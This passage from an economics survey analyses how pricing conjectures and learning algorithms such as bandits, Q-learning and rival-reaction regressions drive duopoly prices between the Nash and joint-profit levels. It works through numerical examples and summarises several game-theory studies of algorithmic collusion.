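Suppose both firms in the example charge 1.67 and each expects the other to match any price change in full (ν = 1). Firm 1 cuts its price by 0.1 and keeps it there until firm 2 has chosen its best price again. Firm 2 keeps its conjectured slope but redraws its conjectured line through the new prices, and cuts its own price by only 0.054. Firm 1 lowers its conjectured slope to 0.54. Before firm 1 acts on this result, firm 2 runs the same test and also arrives at 0.54. With this lower slope, both firms respond less strongly than they did during the tests, so 0.54 already overstates how much each will respond to the other.

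In general, each round of testing replaces the conjectured slope ν with the slope of the rival's actual response:

ν' = C / (2B - C ν)

| Round | Conjectured slope | Price of both firms | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.08 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Limit | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

The price falls from the joint-profit level to the consistent price of 0.99 within a few rounds and stops there. Firms that start at the Nash price with ν = 0 reach the same price from below, with slopes of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.41. Wellman and Hu's learner could settle on any of a continuum of conjectures, whereas firms that measure each other's responses converge to a single conjecture.

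Either firm would gain by correcting its belief alone, but once both have done so, both earn less than the 0.83 they started with.

### Why the slopes settle

Near a fixed point, each round multiplies a small error in the slope by the derivative of the revision map, which is

C² / (2B - C ν)² = (ν')²

At a fixed point ν' equals ν, so the factor is ν². At 0.41 the factor is 0.17, so each round leaves about a sixth of the error. At the other fixed point, 2.45, it is 6, so even a tiny error drives the firms away. The two fixed points always multiply to 1 because the first and last coefficients of Cν² - 2Bν + C = 0 are equal. As long as C is smaller than B, one fixed point is below 1 and stable, and the other is above 1 and unstable.

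The firms don't have to start close to 0.41. A firm has a best price only if its slope is below 1.43, and after one round any such slope is below 0.7, for which the price is below 1.23. A single accurate test by both firms therefore rules out any belief that supports a price near 1.67.

Convergence is slower when the products are more alike. With C = 0.99 the stable slope is 0.87, and each round removes only a quarter of the error. The extreme case is the market in which two firms without costs choose quantities of an identical product and the price is 1 minus their combined output. There the revision is

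ν' = -1 / (2 + ν)

and its only fixed point is -1, where the derivative is exactly 1. Firms that start from the joint-profit price with ν = 1 revise their slopes to -0.33, -0.60 and -0.71, and the price falls from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/6 and 1/8. After ten rounds it is still 0.045, and it takes 50 rounds to fall below 0.01. A slope slightly below -1 would even drift away from -1, although a firm with that belief would think that selling more raises the price. If each round takes months, firms in such a market could keep prices well above cost for years while steadily correcting their beliefs.

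### How the timing of a test changes the result

All of this assumes that a firm keeps its new price in place until its rival has responded, and that the rival is not running its own test at the same time. If firm 1 changes its price for one period and looks only at firm 2's price in that period, firm 2 has no time to react, so firm 1 records a slope of 0. If both firms test this way, they return to the Nash price of 0.77.

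If both firms instead test their beliefs by cutting their prices by 0.1 at the same time, each sees the other make an equal cut. Both conclude that their belief in full matching was right and go back to 1.67. This is the same error as with correlated price experiments. Firms that revise their beliefs in good faith can therefore end up at 0.77, 0.99 or 1.67, depending on when they test and how long they wait.

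### Players with several decisions

Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium*, study mutual revision for any two players with quadratic costs. Each player may control several quantities at once, as a firm with several products does. If each controls only one, player i's cost is

f_i = ½ R_i x_i² + S_i x_i x_j + ½ T_i x_j² + linear terms

(The letters here replace their A, B and D, which would clash with those of the demand function.) For a firm, the cost is simply minus the profit, so in the example R = 2, S = -0.7 and T = 0. Let ν_i be the slope that player i expects of player j. The conjectures are consistent if

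ν_j (R_i + S_i ν_i) + S_i + T_i ν_i = 0

holds for both players. These are coupled Riccati equations, a kind of quadratic equation common in control theory, and "coupled" means that each contains both players' slopes. Solving for ν_j gives the revision map again.

Two rounds of revision in the example turn a firm's slope into

ν'' = (1.4 - 0.49 ν) / (3.51 - 1.4 ν)

The numerator and the denominator are both linear in ν. We can therefore represent the slope by an arrow with coordinates (1, ν), and two rounds of revision multiply this arrow by the matrix

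M = [3.51, -1.4; 1.4, -0.49]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The new slope is the arrow's second coordinate divided by its first. M has two eigenvectors, which are directions that it stretches but does not turn. It stretches (1, 0.41) by a factor of 2.94 and (1, 2.45) by a factor of 0.08, and these factors are its eigenvalues. Any other arrow is a mixture of the two. With repeated multiplication the part along (1, 0.41) outgrows the rest, so the slope approaches 0.41.

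The stability theorem of Calderone and colleagues extends this to larger problems. If player 1 makes d_1 decisions and player 2 makes d_2, player 1's conjecture is a matrix of slopes L_1, and M has d_1 + d_2 rows and columns. To find a consistent conjecture:

1. Choose d_1 eigenvectors of M and write them side by side as columns. They span a subspace, a set of directions that M maps into itself.
2. Call the top d_1 rows Y and the remaining rows X.
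3. If Y has an inverse, L_1 = X Y⁻¹ is a fixed point of the revision process.

With two and three decisions there are already ten ways to choose. The theorem states that the fixed point is locally stable exactly when the chosen eigenvectors belong to the d_1 eigenvalues of largest magnitude, because the other directions fade away in comparison. If these eigenvalues are all strictly larger in magnitude than the rest, only one choice qualifies, which is why there is usually a single stable candidate. (In describing their numerical examples, Calderone and colleagues write "smallest" instead, apparently by mistake. In the two-firm example that would select 2.45.)

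Eigenvalues can also be pairs of complex numbers, which describe rotation. Both members of a pair have the same magnitude, so if only one of them is among the d_1 largest, neither direction dominates and the slopes keep oscillating. The two firms' slopes would do this if C were larger than B, which the demand function rules out. With C = 1.2, for instance, a slope of 0 would become 0.6, 0.94, 1.37, 3.39, -0.58, 0.44 and so on, without ever settling.

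Stability does not guarantee that the players are doing what they think is best. The equations only ensure that a small change in a player's action would leave its expected cost unchanged, which is true at a maximum as well as at a minimum. For a minimum, the player also needs

R_i + 2 S_i ν_i + T_i ν_i² > 0

In the example this is 2 - 1.4ν, which is positive at ν = 0.41. But if both players had R = 1, S = -0.5 and T = -4, their revisions would converge to a slope of -5.83, at which each player would choose its worst action. This condition therefore needs a separate check.

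In simulations, Calderone and colleagues started two players, one with two decisions and one with three, at the Nash equilibrium and let them revise their conjectures 20 times. The conjectures converged to the stable candidate, and both players ended up with lower costs than at the Nash equilibrium, although the theory does not guarantee this. Before the conjectures converged, each player mispredicted the other's actions. The same process converged in five random games where the players had 50 and 60 decisions.

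These players calculate each other's responses from known costs and current conjectures, so they do not have to observe any reactions. Competing firms rarely know each other's costs and conjectures, so they would have to measure the responses.

### People against a program

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, had a program measure such responses in people. They recruited 20 participants online for each of three experiments. Each participant moved a cursor left or right to set an action h between -1 and 1, and tried to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar showed the participant's cost, which depended on both h and the program's action m, which the participant could not see.

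In the first experiment, the program either held m at its Nash value of -0.2 or adjusted it towards its own best reply, which was to copy h. When m stayed fixed, participants settled close to their Nash action of -0.2. When the program copied them at once, they moved to about 0.2, the best choice for someone who knows that the program will follow. Participants could not see the program's reaction, but they took account of it by watching the bar.

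The second experiment tested the revision of conjectures. The program used the rule m = Lh in pairs of 20-second trials, and in the second trial of each pair it added a constant to m. It divided the change in the participant's median action by the change in its own, which gave it an estimate of the participant's response slope. It then calculated the best L against that slope and repeated the procedure, for ten rounds in total. In theory, each round replaces L by

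(9L + 5) / (2L + 10)

This takes L from 1 to 1.17, then 1.26, and eventually 1.35, roughly halving the error each time. Meanwhile, the participants' response slope should go from -0.2 to -0.54.

By the last round, neither slope differed significantly from its predicted value, but with 20 participants this is only modest evidence that the slopes had reached their consistent values. The actions had moved in the predicted direction but fell significantly short of the predicted 0.28 for participants and 0.37 for the program.

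The program's beliefs improved, but its cost rises from 0.020 at the start to 0.043 at the predicted equilibrium, while the participant's falls from 0.080 to 0.060. Each new rule was the program's best reply to the behaviour it had just measured, but participants then changed their behaviour in response.

A firm could copy this procedure by changing its price, holding it there and recording where its rival settles. But participants had a simpler task than a rival firm, because they only had to find the cursor position with the smallest bar and did not run tests of their own. The experiment shows that a program can find a consistent conjecture against someone who optimises patiently, but not whether two programs that test each other would also find one.

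In the third experiment, the program tried slightly different values of L and moved towards those that lowered its own cost, instead of estimating responses. This is a simple form of what AI researchers call opponent shaping. L fell from 1 towards 0.45, and the program's cost fell close to its minimum, which left the participants worse off. A program that learns how its own rule changes the other side's behaviour therefore need not stop at a consistent conjecture.

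### Beliefs about demand

*Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief–Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2022) studies players who are unsure about their payoffs, not about each other's reactions. A shared platform records everyone's actions and payoffs, uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of a finite list of possible payoff functions, and announces the result. The players then adjust their actions, for instance by choosing best replies. Wu and colleagues prove that actions and beliefs converge together if the actions would converge under any fixed belief. In the limit, every payoff function that still has positive probability correctly predicts the payoffs of the actions players take.

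The belief can still be wrong about other actions. Suppose the platform considers two demand functions equally likely, the true one and 0.83 - 0.8p_i + 0.7p_j. If both firms maximise expected profit, they charge 0.83. Both functions predict sales of 0.75 at that price, so no one can tell from the sales data which is true, and the price stays above 0.77.

Wu and colleagues give two conditions that together make such a resting point locally stable. The belief must predict payoffs correctly for all actions near the current ones, and players who start near those actions must stay near them. The belief about demand fails the first condition. If one firm tries a price of 0.93, the two functions predict sales of 0.65 and 0.67, and with enough data the firm can tell which is right. When payoffs are concave, as profits are here, such small experiments are enough to bring players to the equilibrium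 they would reach with full information.

That equilibrium is the Nash price of 0.77, not the consistent price of 0.99, even though both theories require beliefs to be right near the current prices. The prices differ because the platform, which independent learners lack, uses both firms' prices to estimate demand, and each firm then takes its rival's price as given.

### Conjectures learned in advance

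In a Stackelberg game, one or more leaders act first and a follower responds. In *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games*, Morri, Le Cadre and Brotcorne (2025) let leaders hold conjectures about each other as well as about the follower. Their algorithm first picks random actions, calculates every player's best reply to them, adds noise, and fits the conjectures to these data. It then keeps the conjectures fixed while each leader gradually improves its action.

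Morri and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, the leaders' actions converge to a local equilibrium. Once the conjectures are fixed, a leader's expected payoff depends only on its own action, so the leaders no longer disturb each other's learning. But their expectations need not be correct. If the two firms used this method, each would learn its rival's best-reply formula in the first stage. As in the test of Hahn's rational conjectures, both would then charge 0.89 and wrongly expect the other to charge 0.81, so prices would settle without reaching a conjectural equilibrium.

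The training data are also hard to obtain. Morri and colleagues compare the first stage to cheap talk, which is communication before a game that does not directly affect payoffs. But rival firms are unlikely to tell each other how they would respond to prices that nobody has charged.

Morri and colleagues also revisit a game that Geert Jan Olsder published in 2009, whose payoffs look like the profits of two firms with unit costs of 84 and 50. In the Nash equilibrium, the prices are 124 and 62, and the players earn 19,980 and 6,722. With consistent conjectures, the prices rise to 164 and 81, and the players' earnings rise to 32,321 and 19,220. Morri and colleagues call this a paradox because players with limited rationality do better than fully rational ones. They add that a player would have to know the other's payoff function to calculate a consistent conjecture.

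If both players could measure responses, the revision map would take them to the same result, with conjectured slopes of 0.36 for the first player and 1.2 for the second. The slope above 1 does not prevent convergence here, because two rounds of revision multiply an error by 0.36² × 1.2², or about 0.18.

### Selection by profit

The evolutionary arguments for consistent conjectures require no information about reactions, because profits alone determine which conjectures spread. Dixon and Somma argue that this answers critics such as Makowski, because consistent conjectures then result from selection over time and not from firms' reasoning. As Possajennikov (2004) points out, Dixon and Somma showed that such a process converges, whereas Müller and Normann showed that consistent conjectures are evolutionarily stable, meaning that once they are common, a few firms with other beliefs cannot displace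 them. Possajennikov finds that the link between consistency and evolutionary stability also holds outside the particular markets in those studies.

If a game has several consistent conjectures, the population's initial mix of conjectures can determine which one spreads. *The evolution of mixed conjectures in the rent-extraction game* models a population with three possible conjectures, in which the more successful ones become more common. The population can end up all holding the same consistent conjecture. Several conjectures can also coexist in equilibrium, but these mixed equilibria are not evolutionarily stable. They lie on the boundaries between sets of starting points that lead to different outcomes.

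The result also depends on whom firms compare themselves with. In the example, the difference between the two firms' profits is

(p_1 - p_1²) - (p_2 - p_2²)

so the firm whose price is closer to 0.5 always earns more than its direct rival. A firm with ν = 0 earns 0.68 against a rival with ν = 0.41, which earns only 0.60. If the less successful firm in a single market copies the other, slopes will fall below the consistent value, and if firms try low enough slopes, they can fall to -1, where both charge 0.5. Consistent conjectures win only if firms compare themselves with a large population and meet rivals from it at random.

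A software company that selects the slopes could favour the opposite extreme. If it gives both firms in each market the same slope and keeps the one that earns the most across markets, it will choose ν = 1, which leads to the joint-profit price.

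## Recurrent jumps from competitive to collusive prices

Two firms can learn to charge the Nash price and still charge far more for long periods. Cho and Williams's model uses the parameter values of the running example, and learning in it converges only to the Nash price of 0.77. Yet in their simulations both prices repeatedly jump from 0.77 to almost 1.67, stay there for a while and then fall back.

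Cho and Williams's firms know how their sales depend on both prices, and each records the other's price. They use these records to estimate how the rival reacts, which leads to a different error from the omitted-variable bias in Light and Wang's model. Sellers in that model could avoid the bias by recording their rivals' prices.

### Two models of the rival

Each firm considers two models of its rival. In the constant model, the rival's price is a fixed number m, whatever the firm does. In the reactive model, it lies on the line k + νp_i. In every period, each firm goes through the same steps:

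1. It calculates the best price under each model, counting only the current period's profit.
2. It charges a weighted average of the two prices plus a random shock, which is independent of its rival's.
3. It sees both prices and updates its estimates. It moves m a fraction λ of the way to the rival's latest price, and refits the line by least squares, with more weight on recent periods.
4. It moves the weight on the reactive model a fraction λ of the way to 1 if that model has the higher average profit so far, and towards 0 otherwise.

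The fraction λ is called the gain. Most of the simulations use a gain of 0.01, which means a price from 69 periods ago counts half as much as the latest one. If the gain is instead 1/t in period t, all periods count equally.

Cho and Williams show in Proposition 3.1 that the estimated slope ν converges to zero and the intercept k to the Nash price. Average profits converge to the Nash profit, whichever models the firms use. Because the shocks are independent, the two prices are unrelated in the long-run data. Zero is therefore the only self-confirming slope, although many others would be self-confirming if there were no shocks.

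The paper gives two standard deviations for the shocks, 0.05 in a caption (stated as a variance of 0.0025) and 0.025 in the text. Cho and Williams report a profit of 0.591, which fits the smaller figure better. Random price changes lower a firm's average profit by their variance, so firms at the Nash price would earn 0.591 with the smaller shocks and 0.589 with the larger ones. The calculations below use 0.05, which makes jumps harder to start.

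### One episode

An episode begins when the two firms' shocks happen to move in the same direction for a while. Both firms calculate their slopes from the same pairs of prices, so a chance correlation raises both estimates at once. Firms that learn separately can therefore act almost in unison.

Each firm now believes that its rival will partly follow a price increase, so each raises its price. Suppose both charge d more than the Nash price, which is still the average in their data. The common increase adds d² to both the covariance of the prices and their variance, while the independent shocks add σ² to the variance only. The new data therefore show a slope of

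d² / (d² + σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the shocks. Cho and Williams use this expression in their proof. With the example's numbers it gives:

| Slope both firms believe in | Price both charge | Slope in the new data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 1.05 | 0.97 |

New data pull the slope back down if it is below about 0.03 and push it further up if it is above that. Chance alone often produces slopes of 0.07 when the gain is 0.01, but prices jump less often than these figures suggest. The calculation holds the average price in the data at the Nash level, whereas in the model this average follows prices upwards, which weakens the effect. New shocks can also reverse a movement before it accelerates.

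Once prices start to rise in the simulations, they go from the Nash level to near the joint-profit level in just a few periods, because points far from the others strongly influence a least-squares estimate. After a long spell around 0.77, a single period in which both firms charge 0.97 is enough to raise both slopes from zero to about 0.14.

Large jumps go upwards because a negative chance correlation does not cause a similar collapse. If both firms come to believe the slope is negative, both cut their prices, so their prices again move together. Since d² is positive whether d is positive or negative, the new data show a positive slope, which corrects the belief.

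The rise ends near 1.67, where a firm that expects full matching has no reason to charge more. From then on only the independent shocks move prices, and the joint increase fades from the data. Both firms start to cut prices slightly, until one makes a larger cut. If firm 1 stops expecting a reaction while firm 2 still charges 1.67, firm 1 cuts to 1.08 and firm 2 then cuts to 0.88, which begins the usual sequence of best replies. In the simulations, too, the first firm drops its price part of the way and the second later undercuts it. Small differences in the shocks determine which firm cuts first. In one simulation, price-cutting began around period 1,000 and again around period 3,100, with the firms' roles reversed the second time.

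Cho and Williams compare these episodes to the price wars in well-known theories of cartels. In those theories firms cut prices to punish a suspected cheat, whereas here they cut prices because their beliefs change.

### Why the waiting times grow so fast

Cho and Williams use large-deviation theory, which describes how quickly the probability of a rare event shrinks as the amount of data grows, to find out how often prices jump. For example, a fair coin lands heads at least 60% of the time in 38% of runs of 10 tosses, in 3% of runs of 100, and in fewer than one in a billion runs of 1,000. Lowering the gain λ has a similar effect to adding tosses, because the firm averages over roughly 1/λ periods, so a misleading correlation needs a longer series of coincidences.

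The method comes from *Escape Dynamics in Learning Models* (Williams, 2018), which treats a jump as the result of a series of disturbances that push beliefs away from their usual path. Each disturbance is assigned a value that is higher the less likely it is, and S is the lowest total value of any series that carries beliefs out of a given region. When the gain λ is small, the average wait for such an escape, in units of 1/λ periods, grows roughly like exp(S/λ).

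Halving the gain therefore roughly squares the wait in these units. For illustration, if the wait is 2,000 periods at a gain of 0.01, or 20 units, then at a gain of 0.005 it would be about 400 units, or 80,000 periods. The theorem determines how fast the wait grows as the gain shrinks, but not its level.

The most likely series of disturbances that can trigger a jump also determines what the jump looks like. As Michael Harrison put it, an unlikely event is "very likely to occur in the most likely way". In the reactive model, the most likely way is for both slopes to rise together. The disturbances only have to carry beliefs past the point where the process reinforces itself. Almost no further disturbance is needed after that, so a jump that gets started usually continues almost to the joint-profit price.

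Smaller price experiments make large deviations much rarer with the constant model but more frequent with the reactive model. In the calculation above, halving the standard deviation of the shocks lowers the critical slope from 0.03 to below 0.01. A firm that experiments less to save money thus makes a jump more likely, as long as it keeps estimating its rival's reaction.

The exponential formula may fit poorly at the gains firms would actually use. Janjgava and Slobodyan (2011), in *Duopoly Competition, Escape Dynamics and Non-cooperative Collusion*, study a similar market and approximate the beliefs by movement along a single line. In their formula, the wait is proportional to 1/λ², so halving the gain turns 2,000 periods into 8,000 instead of 80,000. Their simulations, with gains between 0.0005 and 0.0015, support the approximation. In reply to a related criticism, Williams says that the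 exponential prediction matches simulations of two other models at plausible gains. Jumps become rarer at lower gains under both formulas, but the formulas differ greatly in how much a firm would have to lower its gain to lengthen the wait by a given amount.

Cho and Williams also state that the jumps vanish as the number of firms increases, but they give neither a separate proof nor a simulation. The claim is plausible. If each firm estimates how its rivals' average price moves with its own, the rivals' shocks partly cancel out in that average, so the typical chance slope is a third as large with ten firms as with two. A chance correlation also has to involve most of the firms at once to raise prices together. These effects limit jumps that start by chance, but not the common movement that Baek and colleagues describe, where firms with similar histories adjust in the same direction from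 the start.

### Why firms would keep the reactive model

Jumps recur only if both firms continue to use the reactive model. Cho and Williams report these average profits from simulations:

| Firm 1's model | Firm 2's model | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 0.5913 | 0.5913 |
| Reactive | Constant | 0.5911 | 0.5909 |
| Reactive | Reactive | 0.6796 | 0.6796 |

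Using the reactive model barely lowers a firm's profit if its rival uses the constant model, and raises it by 15% if the rival also uses the reactive model. A firm that knew these figures would choose the reactive model even if it thought there was only a 1% chance that its rival did the same. When both firms use it, their profit index averages 0.36 over the jumps and the quiet periods between them.

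Cho and Williams prove that the weight on the reactive model approaches 1, and in their simulations it is close to 1 most of the time. But the result depends on how a firm compares the models. In the proof, they assign the constant model the Nash profit. The formula in the paper instead calculates the profit each model's recommended price would have earned against the rival's actual price. When the rival charges 1.67, a price of 0.77 would earn 1.07, while matching the rival earns 0.83. A firm that applied this formula would shift its weight towards the constant model during every jump, and the jumps should become rarer.

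The argument works better for a firm that uses one model for thousands of periods, then tries the other and compares total profits. A firm that switches to the constant model no longer raises its price along with its rival, so it loses the high prices it hoped to undercut. The use of the reactive model is therefore easier to defend as a slow choice between pricing programs than as something a program would learn from period to period.

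### Earlier models with the same jumps

The idea comes from macroeconomics. In a 1999 book, Thomas Sargent simulated a government that repeatedly re-estimates how inflation affects unemployment. In *Escaping Nash Inflation*, Cho, Williams and Sargent (2002) analysed this model mathematically. Learning pulls the government towards a single self-confirming equilibrium, but its beliefs occasionally escape from it, and inflation moves close to the best level the government could reach if it could commit to a policy in advance. Cho and colleagues describe the return to equilibrium and the escape with separate differential equations.

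In a 2001 doctoral thesis, long before the debate about pricing algorithms, Williams applied the idea to two firms that estimate each other's reactions. The 2024 model adds the choice between the two models of the rival.

An escape can also bring beliefs closer to the truth. Williams's later article describes a monopolist whose cost and demand shocks are correlated. The monopolist ignores this correlation, so it usually overestimates how sensitive customers are to price and aims for a price of 3.33. Occasionally, an unusual series of shocks leads it to the true slope of demand, and the price rises towards 5, the firm's optimal level. Without the correlation, prices show no such regular jumps. In the two-firm market, by contrast, firms usually believe correctly that a rival cannot react within the period, and an escape leads them to a false belief.

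Cho and Williams's abstract links collusive outcomes to markets with strategic complements. Older models in which firms choose quantities show that such complements are not necessary. In Janjgava and Slobodyan's model, firms see the market price but not each other's output. Each firm estimates how the price depends on its own output, so when outputs happen to move together, each overestimates its own effect on the price and produces less. With their parameter values, the simulated price repeatedly rises from the Nash price of 0.67 towards the cartel price of 1. As with omitted prices, the firms' mistake amounts to a conjectured slope.

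Ellison and Scott (2008), in *Learning and Price Volatility in Duopoly Models of Resource Depletion*, find similar jumps among sellers of a depleting resource such as oil. While the resource is plentiful, the price jumps when both sellers happen to cut supply at the same time. As the resource becomes scarce, both have a reason to sell less, and each mistakenly attributes the resulting price increase to its own market power. With enough scarcity, the cooperative outcome becomes the equilibrium to which learning leads, so a lasting common trend like growing scarcity can keep prices at a level that chance correlations reach only temporarily.

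### What a local test of stability misses

The Nash state in Cho and Williams's model is stable because beliefs return to it on average after a small disturbance. But the disturbance may have to be very small, and the largest one that beliefs can recover from shrinks as the firms experiment less. The usual stability test covers only beliefs near the equilibrium. It correctly identifies where learning ends up, but not how often prices leave that state or how far they go.

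The joint-profit state is also a conjectural equilibrium, but it is unstable because the independent shocks gradually reduce both slopes. A false belief about the rival's reaction therefore explains the high prices in this model, but the firms do not stay at this equilibrium.

Whether the jumps continue depends on the gain. With a gain of 1/t, the slopes converge to zero with probability one, so the jumps eventually stop. With a constant gain, the jumps can recur forever, though they take up a vanishing share of the time as the gain approaches zero. A constant gain makes sense for a firm that thinks its rival's behaviour may change, which is a reasonable expectation when the rival is also learning.

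If the firms change their prices once a day, the 10,000 simulated periods last 27 years, and demand is unlikely to stay the same for that long. If they change prices every five minutes, the simulated periods last 35 days. Prices could then jump several times within two months, and the Nash price would poorly predict what customers pay.

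## Learners without memory or a model of rivals

Many pricing programs are simpler than those of Cho and Williams's firms. They track only how much each of their own prices has earned, and they ignore the rival's price and don't fit a demand line. Two such programs can still end up charging high prices, but whether they do depends heavily on how they explore.

### A market with two prices

Suppose the two firms can only charge 1.67, the joint-profit price, or 1.08, the best reply to it. A firm's profit is then:

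| | Rival charges 1.67 | Rival charges 1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.67 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Firm charges 1.08 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more by charging 1.08, whatever its rival charges, but both would be better off if both charged 1.67. With only these two prices available, the Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 1.08.

A bandit algorithm treats prices like slot machines with unknown payouts. When it charges a price p for the n-th time and earns a profit r, it updates that price's average:

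average(p) ← average(p) + (r - average(p)) / n

The other price's average stays the same. Common bandit algorithms differ in how they explore:

- Epsilon-greedy charges the price with the highest average, but with a small probability ε it picks a price at random.
- Explore-then-commit picks prices at random for a fixed number of periods, then charges the better one forever.
- UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each average and charges the price with the highest total. The bonus is larger for prices it has tried less often. Apart from breaking ties, UCB involves no randomness.

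None of these programs can learn to punish a rival, because they never see the rival's price and cannot make their own price depend on it. A firm that undercuts may still face a lower price later, since its rival's average for 1.67 falls, but the rival's program would react the same way to a fall in demand. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that high prices are usually called *spurious collusion* when they persist only because algorithms fail to find the profitable price cut.

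### Programs that move in step

Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, trace the high prices to what they call synchronicity. Let h be the share of a firm's periods at 1.67 in which its rival also charged 1.67, and l the share of its periods at 1.08 in which its rival also charged 1.08. The firm's averages are then

average at 1.67 = 0.15 + 0.68 h

average at 1.08 = 1.17 - 0.44 l

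If both firms pick prices by tossing separate coins, h and l are both 0.5. The average is then 0.49 for a price of 1.67 and 0.95 for 1.08, so 1.08 looks better. If the firms always happen to charge the same price, the averages are 0.83 for 1.67 and 0.73 for 1.08, so 1.67 looks better. When h equals l, 1.67 looks better only if the firms' prices match in more than 91% of periods.

This is omitted-variable bias again. When the firm charges 1.67 instead of 1.08, its rival's average price is higher by h + l - 1 times the difference, so the firm acts as if its conjectured slope ν were h + l - 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that if the two firms' choices are not positively correlated, the low price looks better in every prisoner's dilemma of this form.

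Two identical UCB programs that break ties in the same way always choose the same price. They start with the same empty record, so they choose the same first price, earn the same profit and again have the same record. Their records never include a case where only one firm cuts its price, and both programs learn to prefer a price of 1.67.

Random tie-breaking does not prevent this. Suppose firm 1 starts at 1.67 and firm 2 at 1.08. Each then tries the other price, so after two periods both have recorded 0.15 for 1.67 and 1.17 for 1.08, and their records stay identical from then on. Both charge 1.08 until its average profit has fallen towards 0.73. The bonus then leads both to try 1.67, which earns each of them 0.83. For this to happen, the bonus for a price tried once has to exceed only 0.58, the difference between 0.73 and 0.15.

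Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, had already found high prices with UCB in a market with linear demand. Long-run prices can reach the level that maximizes joint profit when random demand does little to obscure the effect of a price change, but they are close to the Nash level when it obscures much of that effect. This would make sense if the programs need similar records to keep changing their prices together, because random demand makes the records differ.

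Douglas and colleagues also tested UCB programs with different exploration bonuses. In 73,000 simulated games with random payoffs, 41.3% ended with both programs preferring the high price. When one program started up to 99 periods before the other, 37.7% ended that way. Perfect symmetry is therefore not necessary for this outcome, but the outcome is hard to predict because tiny changes in the payoffs or the bonuses can reverse it.

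Random exploration can remove the effect. Suppose two epsilon-greedy programs both prefer 1.67 but pick a price at random in 10% of periods, so each charges 1.08 in 5% of periods. When one tries 1.08, the other is nearly always charging 1.67, so the trial usually earns 1.17. Douglas and colleagues prove that such programs always end up preferring the low price if the exploration rate, ε, stays constant. Randomness alone does not guarantee this result, however. The researchers also construct two programs that randomise forever but are both much more likely to charge the high price in even periods than in odd ones. This shared pattern correlates their prices, and for some payoffs it makes the high price look better.

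Programs that stop exploring can settle on high or low prices. With explore-then-commit, the probability of high prices falls exponentially as the random phase gets longer. If exploration fades gradually, more of it does not necessarily make high prices less likely. The programs first learn to charge the low price together, which lowers its average profit, while the high price's average still reflects early trials. In simulations of 10,000 periods, high prices were likely when joint profits at the low price were less than about a quarter of those at the high price, with the worst outcome counted as zero. In the example the ratio is 0.85, so the programs probably would not reach 1.67 this way.

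### Spontaneous coupling

Two programs can also fall into step when their experiments are random and independent. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, show this for Q-learning without past prices as a state. The program keeps a value Q(p) for each price and updates only the value of the price it has just charged:

Q(p) ← Q(p) + α (r + δ max Q - Q(p))

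Here α is the learning rate, δ is the weight on future profit, and max Q is the highest value in the table. Without a state, the program adds the same δ max Q whichever price it charged, so it cannot represent a rival's later response, even though the term makes it look patient. Q-learning also gradually reduces the weight on old results, unlike a plain average, which weights all results equally.

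In the two-price market, prices would move in cycles:

1. Both programs prefer 1.67. Firm 1 occasionally tries 1.08 and earns 1.17, so its value for 1.08 rises until it switches.
2. Firm 2 now earns only 0.15 at 1.67, so it soon switches too.
3. Both now earn 0.73 at 1.08. They charge this price in almost every period, so its value falls quickly.
4. They rarely try 1.67, so its value barely changes and still reflects the time when both charged it. Before long, 1.67 looks better again and both return to it.

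Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The programs learn too slowly about the price they are not using, so neither learns how little a price of 1.67 earns when the rival stays at 1.08.

Their simulations use a game in which two players each have 2 dollars and decide whether to put the money into a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Keeping the money is always better for the individual, but both players do better if both invest than if neither does. With 10% exploration and a learning rate of 0.05, the programs invested most of the time when g was high.

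To explain this, Banchio and Mantegazza approximate learning by differential equations, which describe very small and frequent updates, and assume that both programs start with the same values. A state with recurrent investment then exists only if the exploration rate is below

1 - √((2 - g) / g)

For g = 1.8 this threshold is 67%, far above the exploration rates of 10% or less that are usual in simulations. But a player who keeps the money while the other invests gains little in this game, earning 3.8 dollars instead of 3.6. In the pricing example, undercutting raises profit by 41%, and the same method gives a threshold of only about 10%. Moderate exploration could therefore be enough to prevent coupling in some markets. At 5% exploration, the firms would still charge 1.67 about 89% of the time if their starting values were favourable, but other starting values would lead them to 1.08.

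Another remedy is to update the values of all prices equally fast. If the program can calculate what the other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, it can update both values in every period. Since 1.08 always earns more against the same rival price, coupling disappears. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a program with equal learning rates learns the dominant action, the one that is best whatever others do, even if its opponents use different algorithms. A seller would need to know its demand and its rival's price to make this calculation, unless a platform provided the result.

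The speed of learning matters in other ways besides the slow updating of unused prices. *Learning to Charge More* summarises Dolgopolov's 2024 analysis of similar programs playing a prisoner's dilemma as experiments become extremely rare. Under logit exploration, where a program tries an action less often the worse it looks, cooperation is stochastically stable only if learning is fast enough. Results for one exploration rule may therefore not carry over to another.

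### Algorithms that reach the Nash price

An earlier survey by Bichler and colleagues found little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026), the same researchers study bandit algorithms, which they consider more realistic, and reach a more reassuring conclusion about collusion.

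Their main theorem concerns mean-based algorithms, which almost never choose an action whose average reward clearly trails that of another. This average covers all past periods, including those in which the program chose something else. It therefore measures what each price would have earned against the rival's actual prices, and by this measure 1.08 always beats 1.67. (Douglas and colleagues use the term "mean-based" more loosely, for programs that average only the profits they received.)

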